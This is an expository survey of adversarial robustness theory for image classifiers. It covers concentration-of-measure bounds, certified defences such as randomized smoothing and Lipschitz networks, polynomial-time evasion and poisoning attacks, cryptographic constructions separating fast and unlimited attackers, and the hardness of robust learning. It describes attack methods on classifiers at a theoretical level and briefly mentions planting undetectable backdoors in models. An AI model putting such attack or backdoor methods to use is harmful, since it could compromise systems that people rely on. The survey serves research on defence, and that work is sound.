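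Shafahi and colleagues doubted that the number of dimensions alone was responsible. They enlarged the pictures in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the budget grows in proportion to the picture. They also compared digits enlarged to 56 pixels square with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have almost the same number of dimensions. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). They attributed this at least partly to CIFAR-10's greater variety, which gives a lower U.

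Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured concentration directly in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Concentration forces errors to be near other inputs, so they looked for the error region with the fewest inputs near it. For L-infinity budgets, they drew boxes around the densest clusters of training pictures and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then counted the test pictures inside the region or within the budget's distance of it. They proved that the best such region gives the true limit as the numbers of boxes and pictures grow together. For L2 budgets, they built the region from balls instead.

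The table compares the regions they found with published classifiers of similar accuracy. Each entry gives the percentage of errors on unaltered pictures, then under attack.

| Pictures and budget | Best region found | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.35% → 8.28% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.08% → 2.12% | 1.00% → 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.22% → 29.21% | 12.70% → 52.96% |

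On MNIST with the L-infinity budget, the classifier was close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for only 29 of the 53 percentage points, and perhaps fewer, because a better search might find a region with fewer neighbours. Expanding a region that held 5.14% of CIFAR-10 pictures by an L2 budget of 0.49 raised its share to only 5.83%.

Classifiers have since come closer to the estimate. The top RobustBench model described earlier errs on 6.32% of unaltered pictures and 26.29% after AutoAttack. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated an error rate of 18.13% under attack, at the same budget, for an error region holding 5.94% of pictures. The known geometry of CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't rule out further progress, but it doesn't show how to make any. The researchers warn that learning a classifier that errs only in such a region may be much harder, or infeasible.

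A real classifier's mistakes also tend not to fall in the regions that would give the lowest estimate. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricts the search to regions where the correct labels are uncertain enough. This can only raise the estimated minimum, since it leaves fewer regions to choose from.

According to *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), a robust classifier can exist only if the data occupy a tiny part of the input space. Confusingly, the paper calls such data "concentrated", although the theorems above may not constrain them; "localised" is clearer. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether pictures are localised by shrinking high-resolution pictures to a range of sizes. They found that the volume each class occupies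 falls exponentially as the number of dimensions rises. U therefore grows exponentially, and for suitable budgets the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing.

Yet attacks became easier at higher resolution, both on ordinary classifiers and on ones built to be robust. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and the gap shrank as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry together with the data, or the design of neural networks. The second explanation has some theoretical support. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for various convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, when their weights are random. But trained weights are far from random,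 so the result doesn't settle the question for classifiers in use.

The existence theorems are correct, but they are weak evidence about photographs because the best measurements contradict their main assumption. The evidence that real classifiers are vulnerable comes from the attacks themselves.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within the perturbation budget alters the classifier's answer on a given input. The proof covers every such change, so it holds however an attacker searches for one. Such proofs are usually available for only some inputs, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that are proved safe for a given budget.

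Exact methods determine whether a damaging change exists, but they need so much computation that they are limited to fairly small networks. Conservative methods are faster because they may give no answer even when the input is safe. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a method that works with any classifier and doesn't require analysing the network. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy, and reports the most common answer. The noise for each number in the picture is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

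Suppose that the base classifier gives its most common answer, A, with probability p_A under this noise, and its second most common answer with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier answers A everywhere within an L2 distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16.

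Suppose that an attacker moves the picture by a distance t, and the defender knows only that the base classifier answered A on 99% of noisy copies of the original. In the worst case, the boundary between A and the other answers is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's move. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.99) − t/σ), where Φ(z) is the area under the bell curve below z. At t = 1, this probability is 0.63, so A is still the most common answer. It falls to one half at t = 1.16.

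Improving the formula requires knowing more about the base classifier, because this worst case is always consistent with the measured probabilities. A flat boundary is also the extreme case in the existence theorem for bell-curve data, so the results for attack and defence use much the same geometry. According to *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), the error regions with the fewest neighbours in such data are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary.

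### What the certificate leaves out

No one can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this took 110 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. Because the defender relies on a sample, the largest distance they can certify is slightly less than 4σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

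More noise allows larger radii but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the best setting for a radius of 0.5 gave a certified accuracy of 49%, with 67% of unaltered pictures classified correctly. For a radius of 1 the figures were 37% and 57%, and for a radius of 3 they were 12% and 44%. Both figures are needed to judge a classifier, because one that gives every picture the same label is certifiably robust at any radius. For this reason, *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) warns against quoting certified accuracy alone.

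A certificate also applies only to its own distance measure. If the attacker changes every number in a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount, an L2 radius of 1.16 covers shifts of only about 5/255, which is less than the standard L-infinity budget. The certificate does not cover rotating the picture or sticking a large patch on it, unless the resulting change is within the L2 radius. Different kinds of noise can give different guarantees. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adapts the method to attackers who change labels in the training data.

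The theorem also does not fully cover the program that uses it. To avoid giving a wrong answer, the program abstains when the votes are too close. An attacker who moves a picture nearly to the edge of its certified radius may be able to make the votes close enough to force the program to abstain, without making it answer wrongly. If the system must respond, as a car's vision system must, forcing it to abstain may be enough for the attack to succeed.

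### Recent certified results

Many of the best recent certificates limit how quickly a network's output can change. A network is "1-Lipschitz" if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than that distance. When such a network's score on a yes-or-no question is 0.8 above the threshold, no input change smaller than 0.8 can reverse the answer. This certificate requires almost no extra computation and no sampling. But the limits for successive layers multiply. If each of 20 layers might double a distance, the overall limit is about a million, and the certified radius is too small to be useful.

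Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used layers that preserve distances, which keeps the product at 1, and found a way to train them with less computation. Most earlier systems of this kind had no more than 32 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Hu and colleagues trained models with one to two billion, and performance was still improving with size. They report the best results to date for certificates of this kind on CIFAR-10 and two similar collections. On ImageNet, they raised certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that Lipschitz methods also have the best certified results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L-infinity.

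*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard randomized smoothing at nearly ten times the speed. It does this partly by replacing the network with a linear approximation near each input. A guarantee against unlimited attackers would have to account for the approximation's error, because such an attacker would find any input where that error mattered.

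For small networks and budgets, researchers can now prove that an attacker with unlimited computing power could do no better on a set of test pictures than a standard attack does. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tested one CIFAR-10 classifier on 200 pictures with an L-infinity budget of 2/255. A standard attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 54% to 39.5%, and two verification methods proved that 39.5% of the pictures were safe from any attack within that budget. The two methods took an average of about 120 and 305 seconds per picture across the CIFAR-10 tests.

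Getting this certainty means giving up a lot of accuracy. The RobustBench model mentioned earlier, which has a proved accuracy, does far worse under AutoAttack than the leading model, which has no such proof. Some of that difference may be real robustness that nobody can yet certify.

### Existence and search

An attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds on a given image whenever some change within the allowed size makes the classifier err. A certificate, when one is available, proves that no such change exists for that image. The existence of a change can be shown by finding one, or, for most inputs, by a theorem whose assumptions the data meet. None of these results determines how much computation it takes to find a change that works.

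In the example with 10,000 random bits, there are about 10^588 strings within 303 flips of any given string. McDiarmid's inequality guarantees that at least one of them is usually an error, but does not identify which. An attacker need not try them all, however, and *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks for some kinds of concentrated data. Finding errors can also be much easier in practice than in the worst case. Finding the nearest error to a point is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet in the spheres example 1,000 gradient steps were enough to find errors in a network that had made none on 20 million test points.

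Shafahi and colleagues list computational hardness among the reasons a classifier might be safe despite their theorem. A classifier could have errors close to every input and still be safe in practice if finding them were as hard as finding a cryptographic key.

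## Can a classifier resist fast attackers but not unlimited ones?

A classifier can resist fast attackers but not unlimited ones, though so far only on tasks that researchers have built for the purpose. When inputs are made of independent values, like the random strings in the existence theorems, no classifier with a noticeable error rate can do this, because a fast attacker can also find nearby inputs that it misclassifies. The question is still open for photographs.

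### Attacks that come from coin tossing

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, studied inputs whose n positions take independent values. Suppose a classifier errs on a fraction e of such inputs. They proved that a polynomial-time attacker can cause an error on all but a fraction d of inputs by changing, on average, at most

(2/e)√(n ln(2/d))

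positions. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the classifier, but must be able to query it, draw fresh inputs and look up the correct label of any input.

The method comes from research on coin tossing. Suppose that 10,000 people who don't trust each other want to agree on a random yes or no, so each tosses a coin and the majority decides. Someone who can turn over 116 coins after seeing them can get a "yes" about 99% of the time, because the number of heads is rarely more than 116 below 5,000. With a more complicated rule than a majority, it is harder to know which coins to turn over. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted an attack by Kalai, Komargodski and Raz that works for such rules. The positions of the input play the part of the coins, and a wrong label counts as "yes". The attacker goes through the positions in order, keeping track of the chance of an error if random values filled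 all the remaining positions:

1. If some value for the current position would raise this chance by at least τ, the attacker writes in the value that raises it most.
2. Otherwise, if the existing value would lower the chance by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with one that doesn't lower it.
3. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the position alone.

The chance that the finished string is an error starts at e and ends at 1 if the string is an error or 0 if it isn't. At each position the attacker leaves alone, the chance changes by less than τ and doesn't fall on average. These changes mostly cancel out, so n of them usually add up to only about τ√n. If τ is a small enough fraction of e/√n, they will rarely bring the chance from e down to 0, and the string will almost always end up as an error. Each replacement raises the chance by at least τ on average, and the chance cannot exceed 1, so the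 average number of replacements is at most 1/τ, which grows in proportion to √n.

An attacker can't compute these chances exactly, but can estimate them by filling the remaining positions at random many times and counting the errors, so the attack takes only polynomial time.

The dependence on e is a serious weakness because the number of changes grows as the classifier becomes more accurate. For n = 10,000, an attacker who wants errors on 99% of inputs needs 921 changes on average if the classifier is already wrong half the time, and 4,604 if it is wrong 10% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 46,000 changes to a string with only 10,000 positions, so it guarantees nothing. The existence theorem gives 303 changes at the same error rate. An accurate classifier might therefore still have been safe from fast attackers.

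### Smaller error rates

*Computational Concentration of Measure* removed most of that possibility. The earlier attack fails at low error rates because its threshold, τ, is fixed. Suppose the chance of an error is 0.1% and τ is 1%. If the first value in the string would lower that chance to zero, the attacker ignores it because the drop is only 0.1 percentage points, and the attack can then never succeed.

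The improved attack uses ratios. The attacker intervenes when a value would multiply or divide the chance by at least exp(λ). A fall to zero exceeds any ratio, so the attacker always prevents it, and every string ends up as an error. To count the changes, consider the logarithm of the chance, which has to rise by ln(1/e) in total. Each change gains at least λ on average, and chance fluctuations cost at most λ²/2 per position on average. If the attacker makes T changes on average, then

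λT − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/e).

Choosing λ = √(2 ln(1/e)/n) gives T ≤ √(2n ln(1/e)). For n = 10,000 and e = 1%, this bound is 303 changes, the same number the existence theorem gave for 99% of strings.

This figure is for an ideal attacker who knows every probability exactly. The polynomial-time attacker uses estimates instead, and gives up if the probability falls too low to estimate. Its guarantee has the same form, √(n ln(1/(ed))), but with an unstated constant in front.

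The running time is polynomial in n, 1/e and 1/d, so the attack is fast only if the error rate is not negligible. At an error rate of 2^(−128), errors still lie close to almost every string, but an attacker who estimates probabilities by sampling would need at least 2^128 samples. A classifier with such a low error rate could therefore resist fast attackers but not unlimited ones. Suppose a classifier errs only on strings that begin with a secret 128-bit sequence. Changing at most 128 bits of any string can cause an error, but an attacker who can only query the classifier has to guess the secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a hostile use of a similar idea, in which a dishonest trainer holds the secret.

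An attacker also can't succeed by trying random strings near the original. The classifier from the previous section errs on strings with fewer than 4,884 ones. Flipping 303 random positions of a string with 5,000 ones turns about as many zeros into ones as ones into zeros, so the number of ones typically changes by about 17. The drop of more than 116 needed for an error happens less than once in a billion tries. *Computational Concentration of Measure* proves more generally that an attacker who fixes all the queries in advance, or who tests only strings close to the original, may need exponentially many queries. The fast attack avoids this by testing random completions, most of them far from the original, to learn which values matter.

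### Poisoning in polynomial time

The same method works on training sets. The training examples are the coins, and "yes" means that the trained classifier gets a particular picture wrong. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker decides whether to replace each example as it arrives, without seeing later ones, and uses only correctly labelled replacements. With the improved attack and 50,000 training examples, an ideal attacker could raise the chance of misclassifying the picture from 1% to certainty by replacing at most 679 examples on average. This is consistent with defences that limit a classifier's overall error under poisoning, because the attack aims only to make the classifier get one chosen picture wrong.

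This polynomial-time attack is far from practical, though. The attacker has to detect relative changes of about 1.4% in a probability of only 1%. That takes about a million samples, each of which requires training a classifier on a random completion of the training set. The attacker would have to repeat this for each of the 50,000 examples in turn.

These theorems also concern particular kinds of data and distance. Distance is the number of positions or examples the attacker changes, although *Computational Concentration of Measure* extends the result to bell-curve data when the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes. The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility of robust classifiers for images and voice.

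### A task that only unlimited attackers can break

Garg and colleagues showed that for other data, a classifier can resist attackers with limited computing power even though unlimited attackers can fool it. They start with any classification task and any classifier for it that small changes to the input can fool. They then build a related task by attaching a digital signature to every input. The new classifier first checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it gives the same label as the old classifier, and if not, it flags the input as tampered with.

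If all inputs shared one pair of keys, the classifier would need to know the public key, which an ordinary learning problem doesn't provide, and nobody without the secret key could generate new examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new pair of keys for each input and attach the public key as well. Attaching it unprotected would let an attacker alter the picture, sign it with their own key and swap in the matching public key. To prevent this, the construction uses an error-correcting code to turn the public key into a longer string, from which a decoder can recover the key even after a limited number of bits have changed.

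Suppose the code can correct 1,000 wrong bits, the attacker may change up to 1,000 bits in total, and signatures are 500 bits long. Changing the encoded key achieves nothing, because the decoder recovers the original. Changing only the signature doesn't help either, because the picture and its label stay the same even if the new signature is valid. If the attacker changes the picture, they need a valid signature on the new picture under the original key, which a polynomial-time attacker can't feasibly forge if the signature scheme is secure. Such an attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most the old classifier's ordinary error rate plus a negligible amount.

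An unlimited attacker can forge the signature by trying all 2^500 possibilities. If changing 20 bits of the picture fools the old classifier, changing at most 520 bits, including the signature's 500, fools the new one. In general, the unlimited attacker has to change at most one signature's length of extra bits, so signatures must be short to keep this number small. Garg and colleagues obtain short signatures by assuming that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, which is a stronger assumption than that one-way functions exist.

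The new classifier is no better than the old one at recognising pictures. It flags a picture after any change, even a harmless one, unless the attacker can forge a signature. An attacker can always make the system refuse an input by flipping one bit, but the security game doesn't count this as a win.

### Without the option of flagging

Garg and colleagues also built a task for classifiers that must always answer 0 or 1. Each input contains an encoded string x, n copies of a short string, and an encoded public key. The short string is a valid signature on x if the label is 1, and a random string that isn't a valid signature if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid.

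To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to spoil every copy, which takes at least n changes and exceeds the budget. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker has to forge a signature, since the codes protect both x and the key. A polynomial-time attacker therefore has only a negligible chance of success. Without an attack, the classifier makes no errors. An unlimited attacker can forge one signature and write it over one of the copies, which turns every 0 into a 1. Half of the inputs have the label 0, so the classifier is then right only half the time.

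The label in this task records only whether the input carries a valid signature, and the string x could be random noise. The construction proves that a gap between fast and unlimited attackers is possible, but the classifier doesn't recognise anything a person would care about.

The earlier attacks don't apply to either task because the signature depends on the rest of the input, so the positions are not independent. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's method extends to sequences whose later values depend on earlier ones, but only if the attacker can intervene while someone is still generating the sequence, so that later values adjust to each change. An attacker who changes a finished, signed picture has to produce the matching signature without that help.

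### Any such gap needs hard problems

Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If polynomial-time attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones against some learning algorithm, then NP contains problems that are hard on average, and not just in rare cases. The proof turns the search for an adversarial example into a puzzle:

1. Train a classifier on random examples and draw a test input.
2. Write a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the altered inputs that are within the budget and that the classifier gets wrong.
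3. Repeat this many times and combine the formulas into one large puzzle.

Suppose unlimited attackers succeed on 50% of inputs and fast ones on at most 10%. About half of the formulas then have a solution, but a fast algorithm can solve at most 10% of them on average. The large puzzle asks for solutions to 30% of the formulas. It almost always has an answer, but fast algorithms sometimes fail to find one. Garg and colleagues combine many of these puzzles to make a fast algorithm's chance of solving all of them negligible. The proof requires a learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, an easy way to generate new inputs, and an easy way to check whether an altered input is within the budget.

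If P equalled NP, a fast attacker could, under these conditions, find an adversarial example whenever one existed. Any defence that relies on the attacker's lack of time therefore depends on an unproved assumption, whereas a certificate that no adversarial example exists does not. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between what fast and unlimited attackers can do would also provide one-way functions. A one-way function lets someone create a puzzle together with its solution, but the program that writes these formulas doesn't produce their solutions.

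### Would signatures protect real pictures?

Natural pictures don't come with signatures, but a camera could sign every picture it took, and a classifier could accept only pictures with valid signatures. This scheme would use the same cryptographic tool as Garg and colleagues' first construction, and a fast attacker who altered a signed picture would fail for the same reason.

The guarantee would be different, though. In the construction, the public key comes with the input, and anyone can create a new pair of keys and sign anything with it. The signature protects the input only because the attacker isn't allowed to change enough bits to replace the key. An attacker who sends a picture to a real system can replace the whole file. The classifier would therefore need a list of cameras whose keys it trusts, and the number of changed bits would then no longer matter. Such a list is the kind of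 extra information that Garg and colleagues took care to avoid.

Signing also wouldn't prevent changes made before the camera takes the picture. If an attacker puts a sticker on a road sign, or holds up a print of an adversarial example, the camera will sign the resulting picture. Ordinary edits such as cropping would invalidate the signature, and the system would need a policy for pictures from cameras that don't sign. A signature can show that a file is the one the camera produced, but it doesn't make the classifier harder to fool with a genuine photograph. Provenance is therefore a different defence from making the classifier robust, but it is useful where attackers can reach only the connection between camera and classifier.

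An ordinary image classifier could resist fast attackers but not unlimited ones only if its errors were computationally hard to find. The RobustBench model with a proved accuracy shows little sign of this, since AutoAttack already does almost as well against it as an unlimited attacker could. Nobody knows whether errors are hard to find in the leading model, which has no such proof. Garg and colleagues suggest developing certificates that cover only polynomial-time attackers, since these might prove more about existing defences than certificates that cover all attackers. Such a claim would at least be testable, because anyone with an attack could demonstrate it by winning the security game more often than the claim allows.

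### Detecting an attack or working around it

Garg and colleagues' first classifier detects tampering. Another approach is to answer correctly without deciding whether the input is an attack, as randomized smoothing does by taking a vote among noisy copies of the input. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two approaches when attackers and defenders are both limited to polynomial time and a bounded number of training examples.

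In their game, the defender trains a model and gives it to the attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. There is no perturbation budget, so these can be any inputs at all. In defence by detection, the defender either flags the batch or accepts the model's own answers. In defence by mitigation, the defender can still flag the batch, but may also replace the model's answers with better ones. Both kinds of defence have to meet three conditions, except with some small probability:

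- The model has an error rate of at most ε on ordinary inputs.
- The defender doesn't flag ordinary batches.
- For every polynomial-size attacker, either the defender flags the batch or at most a fraction ε of the final answers are wrong.

For classification, a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns the model's answers along with its flag. In the other direction, the defender runs the mitigator and compares its answers with the model's. Suppose ε is 1%. On an ordinary batch, each set of answers is usually wrong on at most 2% of inputs, so the two sets usually differ on at most 4%. The defender flags any batch where they differ on more than 4%, which must happen if an attack makes the model wrong on more than 7% of the batch while the mitigator is wrong on at most 3%. The conversion weakens the guarantee by constant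 factors but adds little computation. According to Gluch and Goldwasser, an earlier result by Tramèr for small perturbations relied on an inefficient conversion, which would not help a defender with limited time.

The comparison works because each input has only one correct label. Two good summaries of an article may share hardly a sentence, so a disagreement on a generative task doesn't show that either answer is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

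Each input in this task has a level. An input at level k includes a proof that its maker knew k different signatures on a fixed message, and a correct answer is another input at level k + √k or higher. New signatures come only from training examples, so a model trained on K examples can't answer much beyond level K. Half of the inputs are encrypted, which hides their level.

The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model its own answers, each at a higher level than the last. For K = 10,000, the attacker needs about 200 rounds to reach a level where the model fails, then encrypts the input at that level and sends it. The attack requires only a constant number of examples. No efficient detector can tell the encrypted input from an ordinary one, even with polynomially more examples than the model had in training. A mitigator can draw roughly √K fresh examples, on the order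 of 100 here, and use their signatures to answer at a higher level than the attacker can reach.

The proof assumes strongly unforgeable signatures, which prevent an attacker from producing even a second signature on a message already signed. It also assumes short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal only that the statement is true, and a special form of fully homomorphic encryption. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, and the special form also lets the attacker confirm that the model fails on the encrypted input. Together, these assumptions are much stronger than the existence of one-way functions.

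Like the tasks of Garg and colleagues, this one was designed to prove a point, and the defender's advantage comes from signatures that the attacker has not seen. Gluch and Goldwasser note that the defender could just as well collect the extra examples during training and keep them secret. The defense depends on the defender knowing something that the published model doesn't contain.

### Attacks that transfer

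The result also bears on whether an attack on one model works on others. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) showed that every learning task has at least one of three things: an attack that transfers between models, a defence, or a way to watermark a model's outputs with a hidden signal. Gluch and Goldwasser considered a stronger conjecture, that any task with a successful attack also has a transferable one. In their task, one attack defeats every model trained on K examples, but no efficient attack transfers to models trained on slightly more, about K + √K. This refutes the conjecture only if a transferable attack has to work on slightly stronger models, rather than just on models with the same resources.

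*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, an October 2026 revision of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper, adds a task in which computing time takes the place of training examples. In this task, the levels count the steps of a long calculation that nobody can speed up much by running parts of it in parallel. If training uses a computation of size S, a defender who has to fix the model in advance always loses to some attacker. A defender who may compute after seeing the input can continue from the point the attacker reached and answer correctly after about √S more steps.

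The revision also proves that classification allows no such separation. A defender who can resist attacks by computing after seeing the input can also detect them. The defender runs the same computation and flags inputs on which its answer differs from the published model's. This takes roughly as much computation as training and answering combined.

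## What can a defender with limited computing power not do?

Defenders have limited computing power too. They have to learn a classifier from data, check that it is robust and sometimes inspect a model that someone else trained. For each task, researchers have found cases that an unlimited defender could handle, but under standard hardness assumptions no fast defender can.

### Four explanations of adversarial examples

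Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. A modest amount of data is enough, but finding a robust classifier from it takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They doubted the first explanation, that no robust classifier exists, because people seem to recognise pictures robustly, if not perfectly. Their evidence against the second, that learning one takes too many examples, is a theorem that few examples are enough if a robust classifier exists and the set of candidates isn't too large. Suppose that one of 2^1000 candidates is perfectly robust, and a learner with unlimited computing power discards every candidate that an attacker could fool on any training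 example. A candidate that an attacker can fool on at least 2% of inputs remains after m random examples with probability at most 0.98^m. After 35,000 examples, the chance that any such candidate remains is below 1%. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 34 examples. But the learner has to test 2^1000 candidates, and each test is itself a search for adversarial examples.

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task to show that the third explanation is possible. Each input is a list of d numbers. Along a few hidden directions, the two classes are well separated, but each closely resembles a bell curve. Along all other directions, both classes follow bell curves exactly. One extra number reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy, but an attacker can change that number with a small perturbation. A robust learner therefore has to find the hidden directions.

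The proof that this is hard applies to learners in the statistical-query model. Each query by such a learner returns the average of some quantity over the data, with an error of up to τ, and the learner never sees individual examples. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples. Answering T queries takes roughly T/τ² real examples, so a precision of one in a thousand requires about a million examples per query. Bubeck and colleagues proved that learning their task robustly takes a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

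This result needs no hardness assumption, but it covers only learners based on averages. That excludes nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for all fast learners, but could not prove it.

### A version built on pseudorandom generators

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers all polynomial-time learners by adding a cryptographic assumption. In its task, one class consists of random strings and the other of outputs from a pseudorandom generator. The first bit of each input again reveals the label. If an attacker overwrites that bit, the classifier has to distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

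A defender with unlimited computing power could do this even after many more changes. Suppose the generator stretches 500 bits to 1,000. It has at most 2^500 outputs among the 2^1000 possible strings, and fewer than one in 2^30 random strings is within 100 bit flips of an output. A defender who could compare an input with every output could therefore almost always classify it correctly after any 50 flips.

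That classifier would take far too long to run. The paper therefore uses a form of the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, described earlier, to construct a task that has a fast classifier but is hard to learn. Anyone who knows the two prime factors of N can quickly tell this generator's output from random bits. A fast classifier could have the factors built in, but a learner that found such a classifier from examples would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption. This is roughly the assumption that nobody can quickly tell squares modulo N from similar-looking numbers without knowing the factors.

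*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that the factors are useful only if the string is intact, so the classifier first has to guess which bits the attacker changed. In a 1,000-bit string there are about 166 million ways to choose 3 positions and about 10^85 ways to choose 50. The fast classifier therefore withstands only a small, fixed number of changes.

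Their own construction avoids this by using an error-correcting code, and it assumes only that one-way functions exist. Let F be a function with a secret key whose one-bit output looks random to anyone without the key. An input in the first class encodes a random string x together with F(x), and an input in the second class encodes x together with the opposite bit. If the attacker changes at most an eighth of the bits, a classifier that knows the key can undo the changes, compute F(x) and compare it with the encoded bit. A learner without the key would have to predict F on strings it has never seen, and no efficient learner can do this noticeably better than guessing.

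If F is instead a function that nobody can compute quickly, even after unlimited time to prepare, then robust classifiers exist but all of them are slow. Bubeck and colleagues' original list left out this possibility.

### Do these tasks explain real image models?

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, which they call a "win-win" result. Suppose a task has a fast robust classifier, but no efficient learner can find one. After an attacker alters the inputs from each class, the two resulting distributions must still be very different, because a robust classifier can tell them apart, yet no efficient learner can. Any such pair of distributions can be used to build a one-way function. Under further conditions, the task can also be used to build a weak form of public-key encryption.

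Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying photographs yielded cryptography of this kind. They therefore suggest, as an optimistic reading, that natural tasks with a robust classifier may also have a fast way to learn one. This argument has a gap because their theorem requires a single efficient attacker who defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Attacks on image models usually follow the gradient of the particular model, so all known training methods could fail to produce a robust classifier for a task that does not meet the theorem's definition of hardness.

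The artificial tasks also differ from photographs. Their designers included one fragile feature that reveals the label and hid everything else behind a cryptographic key or an equally well-hidden pattern. Nobody has shown that the robust features of a dog or a truck are hidden like this. According to Bubeck and colleagues, the best defence on CIFAR-10 in 2018 was less than 50% accurate when images were changed slightly. RobustBench's top model now scores well above that, even under AutoAttack. At least part of the earlier failure therefore fits the fourth explanation better than the third.

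### When data are the obstacle

Even a learner with unlimited computing power can't solve some robust learning problems, because the examples don't contain enough information. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau et al., 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose the first two bits of every input are equal, and the correct label is either always the first bit or always the second. No number of examples can show which rule is right. An attacker who flips one of these bits produces an input on which the two rules disagree, so for at least one of the rules, the learner is wrong under attack at least half the time. The paper also proves that, if the inputs may follow any distribution, only trivial sets of possible rules can be learned efficiently and robustly against an attacker who flips a single bit.

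This doesn't contradict the theorem that few examples are enough, because the two papers define errors differently. Gourdeau and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the correct label of the altered input, whereas Bubeck and colleagues compare it with the label of the original. By the second definition, the two-bit task has no robust classifier, because inputs beginning 00 and 11 have different labels and an attacker can turn either beginning into 01 with one flip.

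Gourdeau and colleagues also studied uniformly random strings and rules of the form "answer 1 if all of these bits are 1". Suppose the rule checks 40 particular bits. About one random string in 10^12 has the label 1, so a learner that sees a million examples will almost certainly see only the label 0, and cannot tell which bits matter. It can answer 0 every time and be almost perfectly accurate. But an attacker who can flip up to 20 bits can make the correct answer 1 on 56% of random strings, and the learner will get those wrong.

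Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, for strings of n bits, a polynomial number of examples is enough if and only if the attacker's budget is at most proportional to log n. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis that extends this work, proves that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the budget. The same is true of richer sets of rules that include these, such as linear classifiers. A learner who may choose inputs and ask for their labels can work out such a rule exactly, so the defender here needs better data rather than more computing power.

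### Checking that a classifier is robust

A ReLU network, a common kind of neural network, uses only addition, multiplication by fixed numbers, and a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification program of the same name, proved that checking properties of these networks is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and in NP. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) showed that the special case of finding an adversarial example is also NP-complete.

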